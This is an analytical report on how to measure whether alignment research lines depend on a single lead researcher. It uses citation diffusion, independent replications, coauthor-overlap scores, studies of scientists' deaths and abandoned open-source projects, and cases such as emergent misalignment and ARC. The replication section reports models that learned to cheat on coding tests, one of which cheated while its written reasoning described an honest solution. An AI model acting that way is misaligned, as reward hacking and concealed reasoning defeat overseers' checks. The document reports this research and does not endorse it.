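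The diffusion measure also overlaps in time with the collapse it is used to predict. A collapse in 2010 means that citations fell sharply between 2008 and 2010, but the diffusion figure comes from papers published in 2008 and 2009, when the decline may already have started. If distant readers lose interest first, low diffusion could be an early symptom of the collapse rather than a cause.

### Applying the measures to alignment

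There appears to be no published diffusion index for any alignment research line, and the data would be poor. Citation indexes usually miss a forum post that builds on another post, which can bias independent uptake in either direction. Suppose 10 of the 20 items that cite our invented line are forum posts, which the index leaves out:

| | By the lead | By collaborators | Independent | Independent uptake |
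|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 items | 6 | 8 | 6 | 30% |
| Index only, if mostly insiders wrote the posts | 2 | 3 | 5 | 50% |
| Index only, if many outsiders wrote the posts | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10% |

Restricting the data to conferences makes this worse for some subjects. Of the 2,182 safety papers that *Whose Safety?* found at machine learning, language processing and ethics venues, only 28 were about AI control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk. A search for citing papers at only those venues would find very few for a research line in these areas.

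A citation may also be a criticism. If 3 of the 6 independent papers argued that the lead's method doesn't work, only 15% of the citing papers would be both independent and favourable. Roytburg and Miller used coauthorship instead of citations in their study of safety and ethics, partly because citations are a noisy signal of how readers received the work. Still, a careful critic may understand a method better than someone who mentions it in passing. With only 6 papers, a funder can read them all and note which use the method, which dispute it and which only mention it. Replication by outsiders is a stronger test than any of these.

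Spread beyond the field is even harder to summarise. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracked citations to 7,332 papers from ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Papers that connected existing topics had a higher share of citing papers from outside AI, while papers that started new topics were more likely to have at least one such citation. One alignment line could likewise have a few devoted readers in economics and another a single reader in each of ten disciplines, and their ranking would depend on which measure we used.

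The study also found that simultaneous discoveries are about ten times rarer in AI than in physics, perhaps because a group that sees a rival's preprint cites it and moves on to other work. If so, some independent citations come from people who had nearly reached the same result. These people could probably continue the work, but in a citation count they look the same as casual readers.

The biggest difficulty is that many alignment lines are young and small. The median subfield in Kang and colleagues' data had 102 papers and about 5,100 citations, and its founding paper was at least 17 years old by the end of the study. The learning-theoretic agenda had six listed outputs in 2025, and emergent misalignment is less than two years old. Kang and colleagues note that small, dense groups may be essential for starting risky projects, so low diffusion in a line's first years is probably normal.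 After five years, the immunotherapy paper had received barely a tenth of its eventual citations.

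## Independent replications and extensions

When outsiders repeat an experiment, build on it or find a flaw in it, they demonstrate some of the skills that a research line would need without its lead, whereas a citation shows only that someone has seen the paper. As with citing papers, such work is independent only if none of its authors is the lead or has published with the lead. In the ten-paper line, only paper 10 qualifies, because P and Q, who wrote paper 9, have both published with L.

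### What outsiders can do with the work

Rerunning the released code is the least informative replication an outsider can do. If the results match, the files are complete and the software works, but the outsider may still not know why the original researcher chose this experiment or what to try next.

Repeating an experiment from its written description takes more skill, because a description always leaves out some decisions. Duede and Evans (2024) recall in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* that by 1975 nobody had built a TEA laser without help from someone who had already built one. An outsider who succeeds from the description alone shows that the experiment does not need that kind of help.

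The UK AI Security Institute tried to replicate an Anthropic result without access to Anthropic's models or training environments. Anthropic had reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tests during training also misbehaved in unrelated situations. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt the experiment with open models. Their models learned to cheat in most of the set-ups, but only some misbehaved much elsewhere. The team also found an effect that Anthropic had not described, in which a model penalised for drifting too far from its starting point was more likely to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest solution.

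That last finding is an extension, which is better evidence than a repetition because someone had to notice a question worth asking. But extensions vary in how much judgement they require. Running the same test on one more model takes little, while explaining why the effect occurs may take as much as the original work did.

Refuting a result is at least as demanding as extending it. The best evidence that a line doesn't depend on its lead comes from people who reach the same result separately at about the same time, because the field would have had that result even if the lead had never worked on it. This evidence covers only that result, since someone who matched the lead's first paper might not have matched the next five. Simultaneous discoveries seem to be rare in AI, so their absence is weak evidence that a line depends on its lead.

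### Why a refutation counts

Key-person dependence concerns whether other people can do the work. Outsiders who find a flaw in a result have usually rebuilt the experiment and understood it well enough to see what produced the result, so a refutation is evidence that others can do the work. It may still shrink the research line, since funders and students tend to avoid failed results.

A recent example comes from research on emergent misalignment, where earlier teams had reported that a little good data reverses the general misbehaviour caused by training on narrow bad data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on harmful and sound financial advice. About 40 sound examples seemed to stop the misbehaviour, and it didn't return even when they trained the model on harmful advice again. But they noticed that the sound answers were much longer than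 the harmful ones, and after they evened out the lengths, training on harmful advice made the model misbehave again. People who can find a problem like this could probably run the next experiment too.

A failed replication without such an explanation is harder to interpret. The original result may be wrong, or the outsiders may have lacked practical knowledge that only the first team has, which would be a sign of dependence. No one can tell which is the case until someone works out why the results differed.

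### Counting teams and months

Two simple measures are the number of independent teams and the time from a line's first paper to its first independent result. To count teams, we can link all independent papers that share an author and treat each linked group as one team. Otherwise, one group with five follow-up papers would count as five teams. The ten-paper line has one independent team, S and T. It makes sense to count reruns, repetitions and extensions separately, because a line may be more fragile if 20 teams have rerun its code than if three teams have extended it.

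If one research line had its first independent result after six months and another still has none after 60 months, leaving out the second would give an average wait of six months, which is too short. The second line should enter the comparison as "more than 60 months".

Both counts also depend on how much an experiment costs and how popular its topic is. Outsiders may take up a cheap experiment on a popular topic within weeks, while an expensive or obscure one can wait for years even if many groups could do it. Outsiders who try and fail often publish nothing, so fewer teams publish than try. A high count is therefore good evidence that a line can do without its lead, but a low count is only weak evidence that it can't.

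### Overlapping authors and drug research

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, tested whether findings hold up better when separate teams have confirmed them. They compared published claims that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity with data from LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots measured how cells respond to thousands of compounds. The two sources shared 51,292 claims, and 60,159 published findings supported these claims while 4,253 contradicted them. A claim counted as replicated if the robots measured a change in the same direction.

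The robotic results replicated 55.6% of the claims, compared with 50.3% when the researchers shuffled those results to estimate the rate expected by chance. The replication rate was 60.4% for the 21,181 claims where the robotic effect was consistent across cell types, doses and durations.

Most claims (89%) had only one supporting paper, so there was no overlap to measure. The main analysis therefore used 2,493 claims that had support from several papers and a consistent robotic effect. For each pair of papers on a claim, Danchev and colleagues computed

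overlap = number of authors on both papers / number of authors on at least one of them

They then averaged this over all pairs:

social independence = 1 − (sum of overlaps / number of pairs)

The score is 1 if no two papers share an author and 0 if every paper has the same authors. Methods and references were scored the same way. The measure of centralization was the Gini coefficient of papers per author, which is 0.41 for the ten-paper line.

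Finally, they rescaled each measure so that the lowest value in the data was 0 and the highest was 1, and estimated how much the odds of replication changed between those extremes. These are the results for each measure on its own:

| Measure | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the literature | 23.20 | 9.08–59.3 |
| Social independence | 6.31 | 4.07–9.79 |
| Independence of methods | 6.30 | 3.44–11.53 |
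| Independence of references | 5.53 | 2.58–11.84 |
| Centralization | 0.36 | 0.27–0.48 |

If a claim with the lowest social independence had a 50% chance of replicating, an odds ratio of 6.31 would mean an 86% chance for a claim with the highest. Going from the lowest centralization to the highest would likewise reduce a 50% chance to 26%.

When the researchers analyzed all the measures together, centralization and support in the literature largely accounted for the effects of the others. Social independence therefore may not have much effect of its own. This is not surprising, because when the same few people write most of the papers on a claim, centralization and overlap are usually both high. The claims also had only about 2.5 supporting findings on average, so the two measures could not differ much.

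Pairs of papers that shared an author disagreed about the direction of an effect 1.1% of the time, compared with 11.1% for pairs that didn't. A research line whose papers all come from one circle of authors may therefore look more settled than it is. Claims with wide support from a centralized community were predicted to replicate about as often as claims from a single paper.

The causation may partly run the other way, with sound claims attracting more teams. The first papers on claims that later gained strong support were already more reliable before other teams joined in, replicating 72.0% of the time, compared with 60.1% for claims that had little support beyond a single paper.

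The study measured whether claims were right, not whether work on them continued after someone left, so it provides no direct evidence about key-person dependence. In a more relevant exploratory analysis of 295 well-supported claims, those first confirmed by papers with overlapping authors ended up with more centralized communities (0.62) than those first confirmed by other people (0.40). Danchev and colleagues suggest that a close-knit first group may discourage outsiders. But part of the gap is automatic, because the centralization score includes the early overlapping papers.

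The study is a reason to worry about what successors in alignment research would inherit. If L left the ten-paper line, P and Q would build on results that almost nobody outside L's circle had checked. The effect size probably doesn't carry over to alignment, since few alignment claims are as simple as the claim that a gene's activity goes up or down.

### The social independence score on the ten-paper line

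The ten papers form 45 pairs, whose overlaps add up to 16.25. The social independence score is therefore 1 − 16.25/45 = 0.64. This seems high for a line in which L is on eight of the ten papers and only one paper is independent.

This happens because the score gives L no special weight. Paper 3 is by L and P, and Paper 7 is by L and R, so they share one author out of three and their overlap is only 1/3. If neither paper could have existed without L, it makes little sense to treat them as two-thirds independent.

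Adding coauthors makes this worse. Suppose L writes ten papers, each with four coauthors who appear on no other paper. Any two papers share one author out of nine, so the score is 1 − 1/9 = 0.89, even though L is on every paper. A lead who supervises a stream of short-term students could easily produce this pattern.

Danchev and colleagues describe the score as the probability that two randomly chosen findings come from disconnected sets of authors. This description is accurate only if every pair of papers has either identical authors or none in common. In the ten-paper line, 33 of the 45 pairs share at least one author, so the probability is 12/45, or 0.27. If we also exclude pairs whose authors have worked together on other papers, it falls to 9/45, or 0.20, and all nine remaining pairs involve paper 10. The share of independent papers, here 1 in 10, is a simpler and more informative measure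 of key-person dependence.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues posted the original emergent misalignment paper in February 2025. In the same month, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues reported a related effect in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025). They trained two models on 100 misleading answers to trivia questions, and both then gave more toxic answers to unrelated prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, average toxicity rose from 0.18 to 0.26 for one model and from 0.20 to 0.32 for the other. This is close to a simultaneous discovery, though a less complete one. The team compared the models only with their versions before this training, so the training process itself may have caused some of the increase. Betley and colleagues had addressed this problem by training a comparison model on secure code.

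The first large extension by a separate team was OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization*, dated 18 June 2025, about four months after the original. In the accompanying paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with insecure code and then produced it with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They also looked for a cause inside the model and found a feature linked to toxic characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better.

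None of the OpenAI researchers co-wrote the original paper, but the two teams were in contact. Wang and colleagues tested their models on 44 of the original team's prompts and thanked Owain Evans, the original paper's last author, for feedback.

Some other early follow-ups had closer ties to the original team. Betley and Evans coauthored the extension to reasoning models that James Chua and others published in June 2025. Daniel Tan, one of the original paper's first authors, led a paper on inoculation prompting as a remedy. Edward Turner and Anna Soligo's team is a borderline case. According to Wang and colleagues, that team produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters and got 40% misaligned answers from one with 14 billion. None of its members had coauthored the original paper, but one, Mia Taylor, coauthored the reasoning paper with Betley and Evans. If we treat Betley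 as the lead, the strict rule therefore excludes the team's work because of Taylor alone.

Teams with no visible tie to the original authors did most of the checking. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, the original paper's main model. They then trained 12 open models on insecure code and found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In most cases where it appeared, stopping training early prevented it and preserved at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Training on reckless medical advice produced misalignment in all 12 models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes another outside test, in which Dickson (2025) found misalignment in well under 1% of answers.

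Later teams have started building on the follow-ups. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's explanation on four open models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and the researchers linked these features to web pages about villains and domination. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined how emergent misalignment depends on the training process, the starting model and the data.

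| Team | Took from earlier teams | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 44 test prompts | Advice datasets, reinforcement learning, internal features |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Main training settings | 240 test prompts, 12 open models |
| Rao and colleagues | Turner's training set-up and harmful financial advice | Matching sound advice, repeated retraining |
| Vetter and colleagues | OpenAI's account of persona features | Four open models, a search of one million web pages |

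Together with Dickson and with Zhang and colleagues, that makes at least six teams with no author from the original paper. To be sure that all six are strictly independent, we would have to check whether any of their members had published with Betley elsewhere. Work was still appearing in November 2026, when *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* ranked eight open models and found that their susceptibility varied enormously. The line would almost certainly survive losing any one of its founders, a conclusion that author shares from a single year's list could not establish.

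### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a larger network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. *Position* (2025) traces the idea to work on images in 2011 and 2014, before its use in alignment, so nobody in alignment was ever the only person who understood the basic method.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge applied it to language models in a report from the company Conjecture. They generated artificial data from known features and found that a very simple autoencoder could recover those features. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so outsiders had to rebuild the experiment, as they explain in *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Sharkey answered their questions, and Pierre Peigne gave them some of the code for generating data. A couple of weeks later, the same outsiders reported in *Replication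 Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* that they had reproduced all the core results on small language models.

The replication shows that capable people could learn the method quickly with Sharkey's help, but not whether they could have done so after Sharkey had left. A count of replications is therefore more informative if it also records whether the original team answered questions.

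By September 2023, Logan Riggs and Hoagy Cunningham, who had worked on the replications as outsiders, had become Sharkey's coauthors. They wrote *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) with him and two others. Within weeks, on 4 October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues published Anthropic's version, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in which they extracted features from a one-layer language model. The two papers have no author in common.

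The two groups that developed the method count as separate under the coauthorship rule, but they exchanged ideas throughout. Conjecture thanked Trenton Bricken for comments on its report, and Bricken replicated its toy experiment at Anthropic. The acknowledgments of the September paper include Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to Anthropic's paper. The groups later partly merged, and the reference list of *SplInterp* (2025) includes Cunningham as a coauthor of Anthropic's next major paper on the subject. Even so, either group could probably have continued without the other.

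Arb Research lists a 2025 update in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but other teams kept using them, including OpenAI and the Bonn researchers in their work on emergent misalignment. Outsiders have also begun to repeat work on a related method. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, Goodfire researchers trained Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders, which trace how features affect one another across a model's layers, on the small model GPT-2. They chose a task whose mechanism researchers already understood, so they could check the answer.

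### The learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda has a much thinner record. No outside team appears to have published work repeating, refuting or independently reaching one of its main results. The best candidates for independent work are Brittany Gelb's introductory piece and Marcus Ogren's paper on infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy did not coauthor.

An introduction shows that someone else can explain the ideas, while a paper on part of the framework is closer to an extension. Before counting either as independent, we would need to know whether Gelb or Ogren had published with Kosoy or learned the subject under Kosoy's supervision. In a research line this small, a single mentoring relationship could reduce the number of independent teams from two to one or zero.

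The ranking also works a little differently for mathematics, where the counterpart of rerunning code is checking a proof. A reader can do this line by line, or a computer can do it if someone writes the proof in a suitable language. A successful check would show that the theorem is correct, but not that the checker knows which theorem to prove next. In an agenda whose goal is a new theory, that knowledge may depend on the lead more than anything else does.

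The lack of outside work doesn't prove that outsiders couldn't do it. They may have lacked interest or funding, and learning the agenda's mathematical language takes far longer than training a small model on bad advice. A funder could find out more by paying a mathematician with no link to Kosoy to check one theorem and then attempt one open problem. The time this took and how often the mathematician had to ask Kosoy for help would be better evidence of dependence on Kosoy than any count of existing papers.

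### Code, models and mentors in common

Teams with no author in common may still depend on the same models or data. Many of the teams working on emergent misalignment used GPT-4o or a model from the Qwen family. Rao and colleagues relied on data from Turner's team, so any hidden flaw in that data would have affected both teams' results.

Duede and Evans argue that this is a general problem. Scientists who share data, methods and colleagues trust one another's results more, but their confirmations are weaker evidence, because they may be reproducing the conditions of the first experiment instead of testing the claim. They distinguish reproducing a result with the same methods and data, with the same methods and new data, and with new methods and new data. The last is the most convincing. They also worry that open science can make the problem worse, when the first good piece of code becomes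 the standard and crowds out alternatives.

Released code makes the whole field more likely to repeat one mistake, but it also makes it easier for someone else to take over the work, an advantage this argument leaves out. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so outsiders rebuilt it. This tested the result more thoroughly than reusing the code would have, but they needed Sharkey's help. Sharing reduces dependence only if people understand the code they borrow. If ten teams use a library that only its creator can repair, all ten depend on the creator, regardless of who is listed as an author on their papers.

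The overlap formula can measure some of this if we apply it to materials instead of authors, much as Danchev and colleagues did with methods. Suppose two teams share no authors, and each uses one model, one dataset and one set of test questions. If only the test questions differ, the teams share two of the four materials they use between them. Their social independence is 1, but their independence of materials is 0.5.

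Mentors and funders are harder to trace. A mentor who suggested the topic and commented on drafts may appear only in the acknowledgements, or not at all. The September 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders credits the MATS fellowship programme with greatly helping one author, and names the Long Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy as supporters of two others. If two teams got their topic from the same mentor or their salaries from the same grantmaker, that person's departure could stop both teams' work.

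## What happened after key people left

If a measure of key-person dependence works, research lines that it rates as more dependent should decline more when their leads leave. Testing this requires scores from before each departure and a record of the line's output afterwards. Nobody appears to have run such a test in alignment. The closest evidence comes from biomedicine, where eminent scientists died while still active, and from open-source software, where key developers stopped contributing.

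### Deaths of eminent life scientists

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010), the earlier of two biomedical studies, tracked the coauthors of eminent life scientists who had died. According to Azoulay and colleagues' summary, the coauthors published less after the star's death, especially if their work without the star was on similar topics. But a study of coauthors can't show what happened to the topic, because other researchers might have taken it up.

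Azoulay and colleagues therefore followed topics in the 2019 version of *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*. Among 12,935 elite life scientists, they found 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. For every paper that one of these scientists published as last author in the final five years of life, the team used a search tool from the US National Library of Medicine to collect papers with similar titles, abstracts and subject headings. Each collection counted as a subfield. The biologist Ira Herskowitz, for example, who died in 2003, had 12 such papers and so 12 subfields. The 452 scientists had 3,076 in total.

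For comparison, the researchers looked for papers from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, whose last author was a star of similar age who was still alive. This produced 31,142 comparison subfields. The researchers assigned each one the death date of the scientist it was matched with, so they could compare what happened after a real death with what happened over the same years when the star lived. The comparison subfields provide an estimate of W1, the output if the lead had stayed.

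| Papers by | Change after the star's death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The star's past coauthors | −20.7% | −29% to −11% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% | +3% to +15% |
| Both groups together | +5.2% | −1% to +11% |

The total rose slightly because coauthors, whose percentage loss was much larger than the others' gain, had written only about 11% of the papers. Weighting the two changes by each group's share of papers gives 0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% = 5.4%, close to the direct estimate. Both effects grew over time. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of this research, followed a similar pattern.

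The 5.2% increase excludes the star's own papers, both before and after the death, so it isn't evidence of negative dependence. If a star had been writing more than about 5% of a subfield's papers, the loss of those papers would have outweighed the gain from everyone else. In the ten-paper line, L is on 80% of the papers, so a 5% rise in the other 20% would leave the line with about a fifth of its former output.

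The two groups of authors are also somewhat mixed, because the researchers could identify only those who held US medical school posts or NIH grants. A former student who had moved to a company or another country would have counted as a stranger. The same problem affects the comparison subfields, so it probably makes the two groups of authors look more alike than they were.

One part of the study comes close to testing an indicator. The researchers calculated the star's presence share in each subfield and split the subfields at the median. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% where the share was high and by 6.5% where it was low, but a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The main results don't split coauthors' papers or total output this way, so they don't show whether a high presence share predicted a larger loss.

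### Why a subfield can outlive its star's approach

Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, not from rivals already working in it. These newcomers worked on its central topics but drew on ideas from elsewhere. Papers by non-collaborators that cited nothing from the subfield rose by 14%, while those that cited any of its earlier work did not rise. Papers that didn't cite the star rose by 16%, twice the increase for papers that did. The new work was also unusually successful, with a 38% rise in papers that ended up among the most cited 1% in biomedicine for their year.

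A subfield in this study is a set of papers on similar topics, so it survives if anyone works on those topics. The star's own approach is narrower. It includes particular methods, assumptions and unfinished plans, and the coauthors, whose output in the subfield fell by 20.7%, are the people most likely to continue it. Suppose L had been trying to prove theorems about when AI systems deceive people, and after L left, newcomers studied deception by running experiments on language models. The number of papers about deception would rise, but work on the theorems would stop. That might satisfy a funder who wanted to understand deception, but not one who had paid for the theory. For a line that people define by its method, the drop in coauthors' output is therefore the more relevant figure.

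Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge an eminent figure. The stars had little formal power to exclude them. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on NIH funding panels and another three were journal editors. Consistent with this explanation, papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited stars but by only 4% after the deaths of the others.

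The star's colleagues may also have discouraged other researchers from entering the subfield after the death. Among subfields of the more highly cited stars, non-collaborators' papers rose by 14% where coauthorship networks were loosely connected and by 7% where they were tight-knit. The difference is not statistically significant, and tight-knit subfields may differ in other ways. Still, it is a reason for caution about assuming that a close circle of collaborators makes a research line safe, since the circle might preserve the lead's approach while keeping out the people who would have revived the topic.

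These findings don't mean that science is better off without its stars, a reading Azoulay and colleagues rejected in a 2018 working-paper version given how much these scientists had accomplished. The newcomers also did not publish more overall, so their papers in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere.

### Software projects that lost every key developer

Software projects provide many more departures to study. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* examined 1,932 popular GitHub projects, using Avelino's bus-factor algorithm to identify each project's key developers each year. A project counted as abandoned when all its key developers had stopped changing the code, and as a survivor if at least one new key developer later emerged.

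Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, most of them less popular. Their full title labels as a myth the claim that "the loss of core developers is a critical issue" for open-source communities, but their results hardly support that label.

| | Popular projects (2019) | Wider sample (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Projects studied | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Lost all key developers at least once | 315 (16%) | 32,689 (90%) |
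| Survived, as a share of those | 128 (41%) | 8,849 (27%) |
| Age of survivors when it happened | Younger than the rest | Older than the rest |

Many projects in the wider sample lost their whole core team, and nearly three-quarters of those never gained another key developer. The word "myth" would make sense only if most of these projects no longer needed one. Some were probably finished, but Nourry and colleagues did not check how many.

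The studies' results differ so much partly because they define departure differently. The 2019 study counted a developer as gone if their last change came at least a year before the project's most recent change. If a project's only developer quit and nobody touched the code again, the developer's last change was also the project's last, so the study recorded no departure. It therefore missed projects that died immediately, and the true survival rate was probably below 41%. The 2024 study appears to count a developer as gone after a year without changes, whether or not anyone else was still working, which would include both dead and finished projects.

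Some departures were only long breaks. In the 2019 data, 18% of key developers had returned after more than a year without making a change.

Of the projects in the 2019 study that survived losing their key developers, 86% gained a single new key developer, and 64% recovered within a year. In 52% of the survivors, all the new key developers had contributed before the old ones left, while in 41% they were all newcomers. The researchers emailed the new developers to ask why they had taken over, and 33 replied. The most common reason, given by 17, was that they used the software themselves. One had found bugs while using the project in their own products and decided to fix them. The most common obstacle was lack of time, followed by difficulty getting permission to change the main copy of the code, sometimes because the people who could grant it had left.

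Projects with a bus factor of 1 made up 57% of the 2019 sample but 66% of the losses, so roughly 19% of them lost all their key developers, compared with 13% of the other projects. A gap in this direction is almost guaranteed, since one person is more likely to leave than two or three are to leave together. Neither study reports whether projects with higher bus factors recovered more often, which would be more useful to know. Both studies compared survivors with other projects by age, files, commits and number of contributors, but their results conflict on three of the four. Survivors had fewer commits and contributors than other projects in the 2019 study, but more in the 2024 study.

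A higher bus factor also protects a project less if its key people leave for the same reason. The Point Cloud Library had a bus factor of 6, and all six developers had left by June 2015. The nonprofit that had supported it financially stopped updating its website in 2014. If the money did run out, all six may have depended on a single source of funding, which the bus factor doesn't measure.

### How far these results carry over to alignment

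Alignment research lines are much smaller than the subfields in the biomedical study. When the star died, the median subfield already had 58 papers that the star had not written. Arb Research found six outputs for the learning-theoretic agenda in 2025, including those by its lead. US medical schools employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, many of whom could move into a neighbouring subfield without changing jobs, while technical AI safety had about 600 full-time staff in 2025.

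The mix of contributors matters as much as the size. Suppose the lead's past coauthors write 90% of the papers that the lead is not on, instead of 11%. If they and the other contributors reacted as they did in biomedicine, the total would fall by about 18% instead of rising by 5%, before counting the loss of the lead's own papers.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields that organise research differently. They suggest that succession may be smoother where people work alone or in very small groups, and that insiders may have the advantage where research needs expensive equipment. Alignment includes both kinds of work. Anyone can start proving theorems about idealised agents after perhaps a year of learning the background, but an experiment on an unreleased model requires a company's permission. Azoulay and colleagues also leave open whether their results apply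 to industrial research, where managers can appoint a successor or close the line.

The biomedical results probably transfer best to lines like emergent misalignment, where experiments are cheap and thousands of machine learning researchers already have the necessary skills, and worst to small theoretical agendas, where I would expect fewer outsiders to join.

The software results are most relevant to shared tools such as TransformerLens, since people take over abandoned software they need for their own work. Other teams can also keep a research line going if they rely on its methods. But few people depend on an unfinished theory, and taking over a research agenda usually requires a salary, unlike fixing a bug, which a volunteer can do in an evening.

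Alignment researchers mostly leave by resigning, and resignations are harder to interpret than sudden deaths. A sudden death has little to do with how well the work was going, so a decline afterwards is probably due to the death. But a lead may resign because the ideas have run out, in which case the line would have declined anyway and the departure will look more harmful than it was. Or a lead may wait until capable successors are in place, which would make departures look harmless. About half of the 452 scientists died after a long illness, so some of them could also have planned for succession, but the main results held for both sudden and expected deaths.

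People who resign can also answer emails, return later or take their best colleagues with them. A study of resignations would therefore measure something different from the complete loss of a person, though alignment funders are more likely to face resignations.

### A departure study for alignment

A study of alignment departures could borrow most of the biomedical design. It should start from a list of research lines active in some past year, including any that have since disappeared, and find out which leads left. The departure date should be when the lead stopped spending most of their time on the line, because papers can appear long after that. The study should also record why each lead left, because a departure due to illness or a government appointment is more informative about key-person dependence than one due to lost faith in the agenda.

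The indicators need to come from at least a year before the departure. Leads often wind down their work before they go, so a presence share from the final months could make a line look less dependent on its lead than it really was. Each line also needs a comparison line of similar age, size and subject, whose output had been growing or shrinking at a similar rate and whose lead stayed.

Suppose the ten-paper line produced all its papers in the two years before L left, and its remaining members produced six in a later two-year period. A comparison line went from 10 papers to 12 over the same time. If the ten-paper line would have grown at the same rate had L stayed, W1 is 12 and W0 is 6, so its dependence on L was (12 − 6) / 12 = 50%. A before-and-after comparison would have shown a 40% drop, and counting only papers without L, as in the biomedical study, would have shown a rise from two to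 six. Those two figures are also correct, but they don't estimate dependence.

Paper counts would not be enough, so for each line the researchers could also list the main problems that were open before the lead left. They could later ask specialists how much progress had been made on those problems, without telling them what the study was about. Counting papers by the lead's past coauthors separately from papers by people who had not written with the lead would show whether the lead's approach had survived or only the topic.

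The final step is to check whether lines with higher presence shares, lower bus factors or less independent work turned out to be more dependent. The field's small size limits this step most. A study of 30 departures would have a good chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.5 between an indicator and dependence, but with 10 departures the correlation would have to be nearly 0.8. Arb Research lists only about 70 agendas, so collecting 30 usable departures might take years. Until then, individual cases can at least show what the data would look like.

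### The Alignment Research Center without Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, in 2021. Its main research line is the search for heuristic explanations, which are formal but not fully rigorous arguments about why a neural network behaves as it does. Christiano and others set out the basic idea in 2022. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, his job there was to design and run tests of advanced AI models. He returned to ARC in 2026, and its staff page now lists him as executive director.

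This looks like a severe test. The founder of a tiny organisation left a theoretical line he had helped create. He left for a government post, which is some reason to think the line was not already failing. A presence share from early 2024 would probably have been high, though nobody seems to have published one.

Work on this line continued. By the end of October 2024, the Alignment Research Center had announced three new papers, including its first empirical one, on estimating the probability that a language model produces a rare output. Jacob Hilton, a colleague of Christiano's, reported in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* that a method drawing on heuristic explanations beat plain random sampling but did not beat methods that search for inputs likely to produce the rare output.

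These early papers are weak evidence that the line could continue without Christiano, because some of the research must predate his departure. He is an author of two of the three, including *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024). Dating his departure by his last paper would place it at least six months too late.

The 2025 work is more informative. In *ARC progress update*, Eric Neyman wrote that ARC was making conceptual and theoretical progress faster than at any time since he first interned there in 2022. He credited a new, more specific goal of estimating a network's average output by analysing its structure, at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time.

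His example shows why this could matter for safety. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding one case by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ attempts. Someone who knew about the conditions could estimate each probability separately with about a million samples and multiply the results.

Neyman is an insider, and his post also advertised jobs, so his view of the pace needs support from other evidence. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) provides some, because it achieved part of the goal. It presents a method for simple, untrained networks and shows, in theory and in experiments, that the method is substantially more efficient than sampling. The paper credits Christiano and colleagues with originally asking whether a general method of this kind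 exists, and Neyman and colleagues with the conjecture that such methods can always match sampling. So at least one person besides Christiano had been supplying direction.

Arb Research's 2025 entry for the line, *Heuristic explanations*, is consistent with this. It lists an estimated 1–10 FTEs, does not name Christiano among the researchers, and includes two outputs by Neyman, one by David Matolcsi and one by John Dunbar.

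The line's content changed during these years, much as subfields did after their stars died. One of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) older hopes was to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer puts this work "mostly on the back burner" and admits he has no idea how it would work. Winer also came from another field. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes him as a physics postdoc, and he is now one of ARC's five full-time researchers. But the new goal grew out of the old one, and nothing suggests that Christiano's absence caused the change, since he might have made it himself.

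Other people left besides Christiano. Of the five researchers that Arb Research named in 2025, only Hilton and Victor Lecomte are on the current staff list. The list does not include Neyman, who did much to set the new direction. Tracking only the founder would have missed this turnover.

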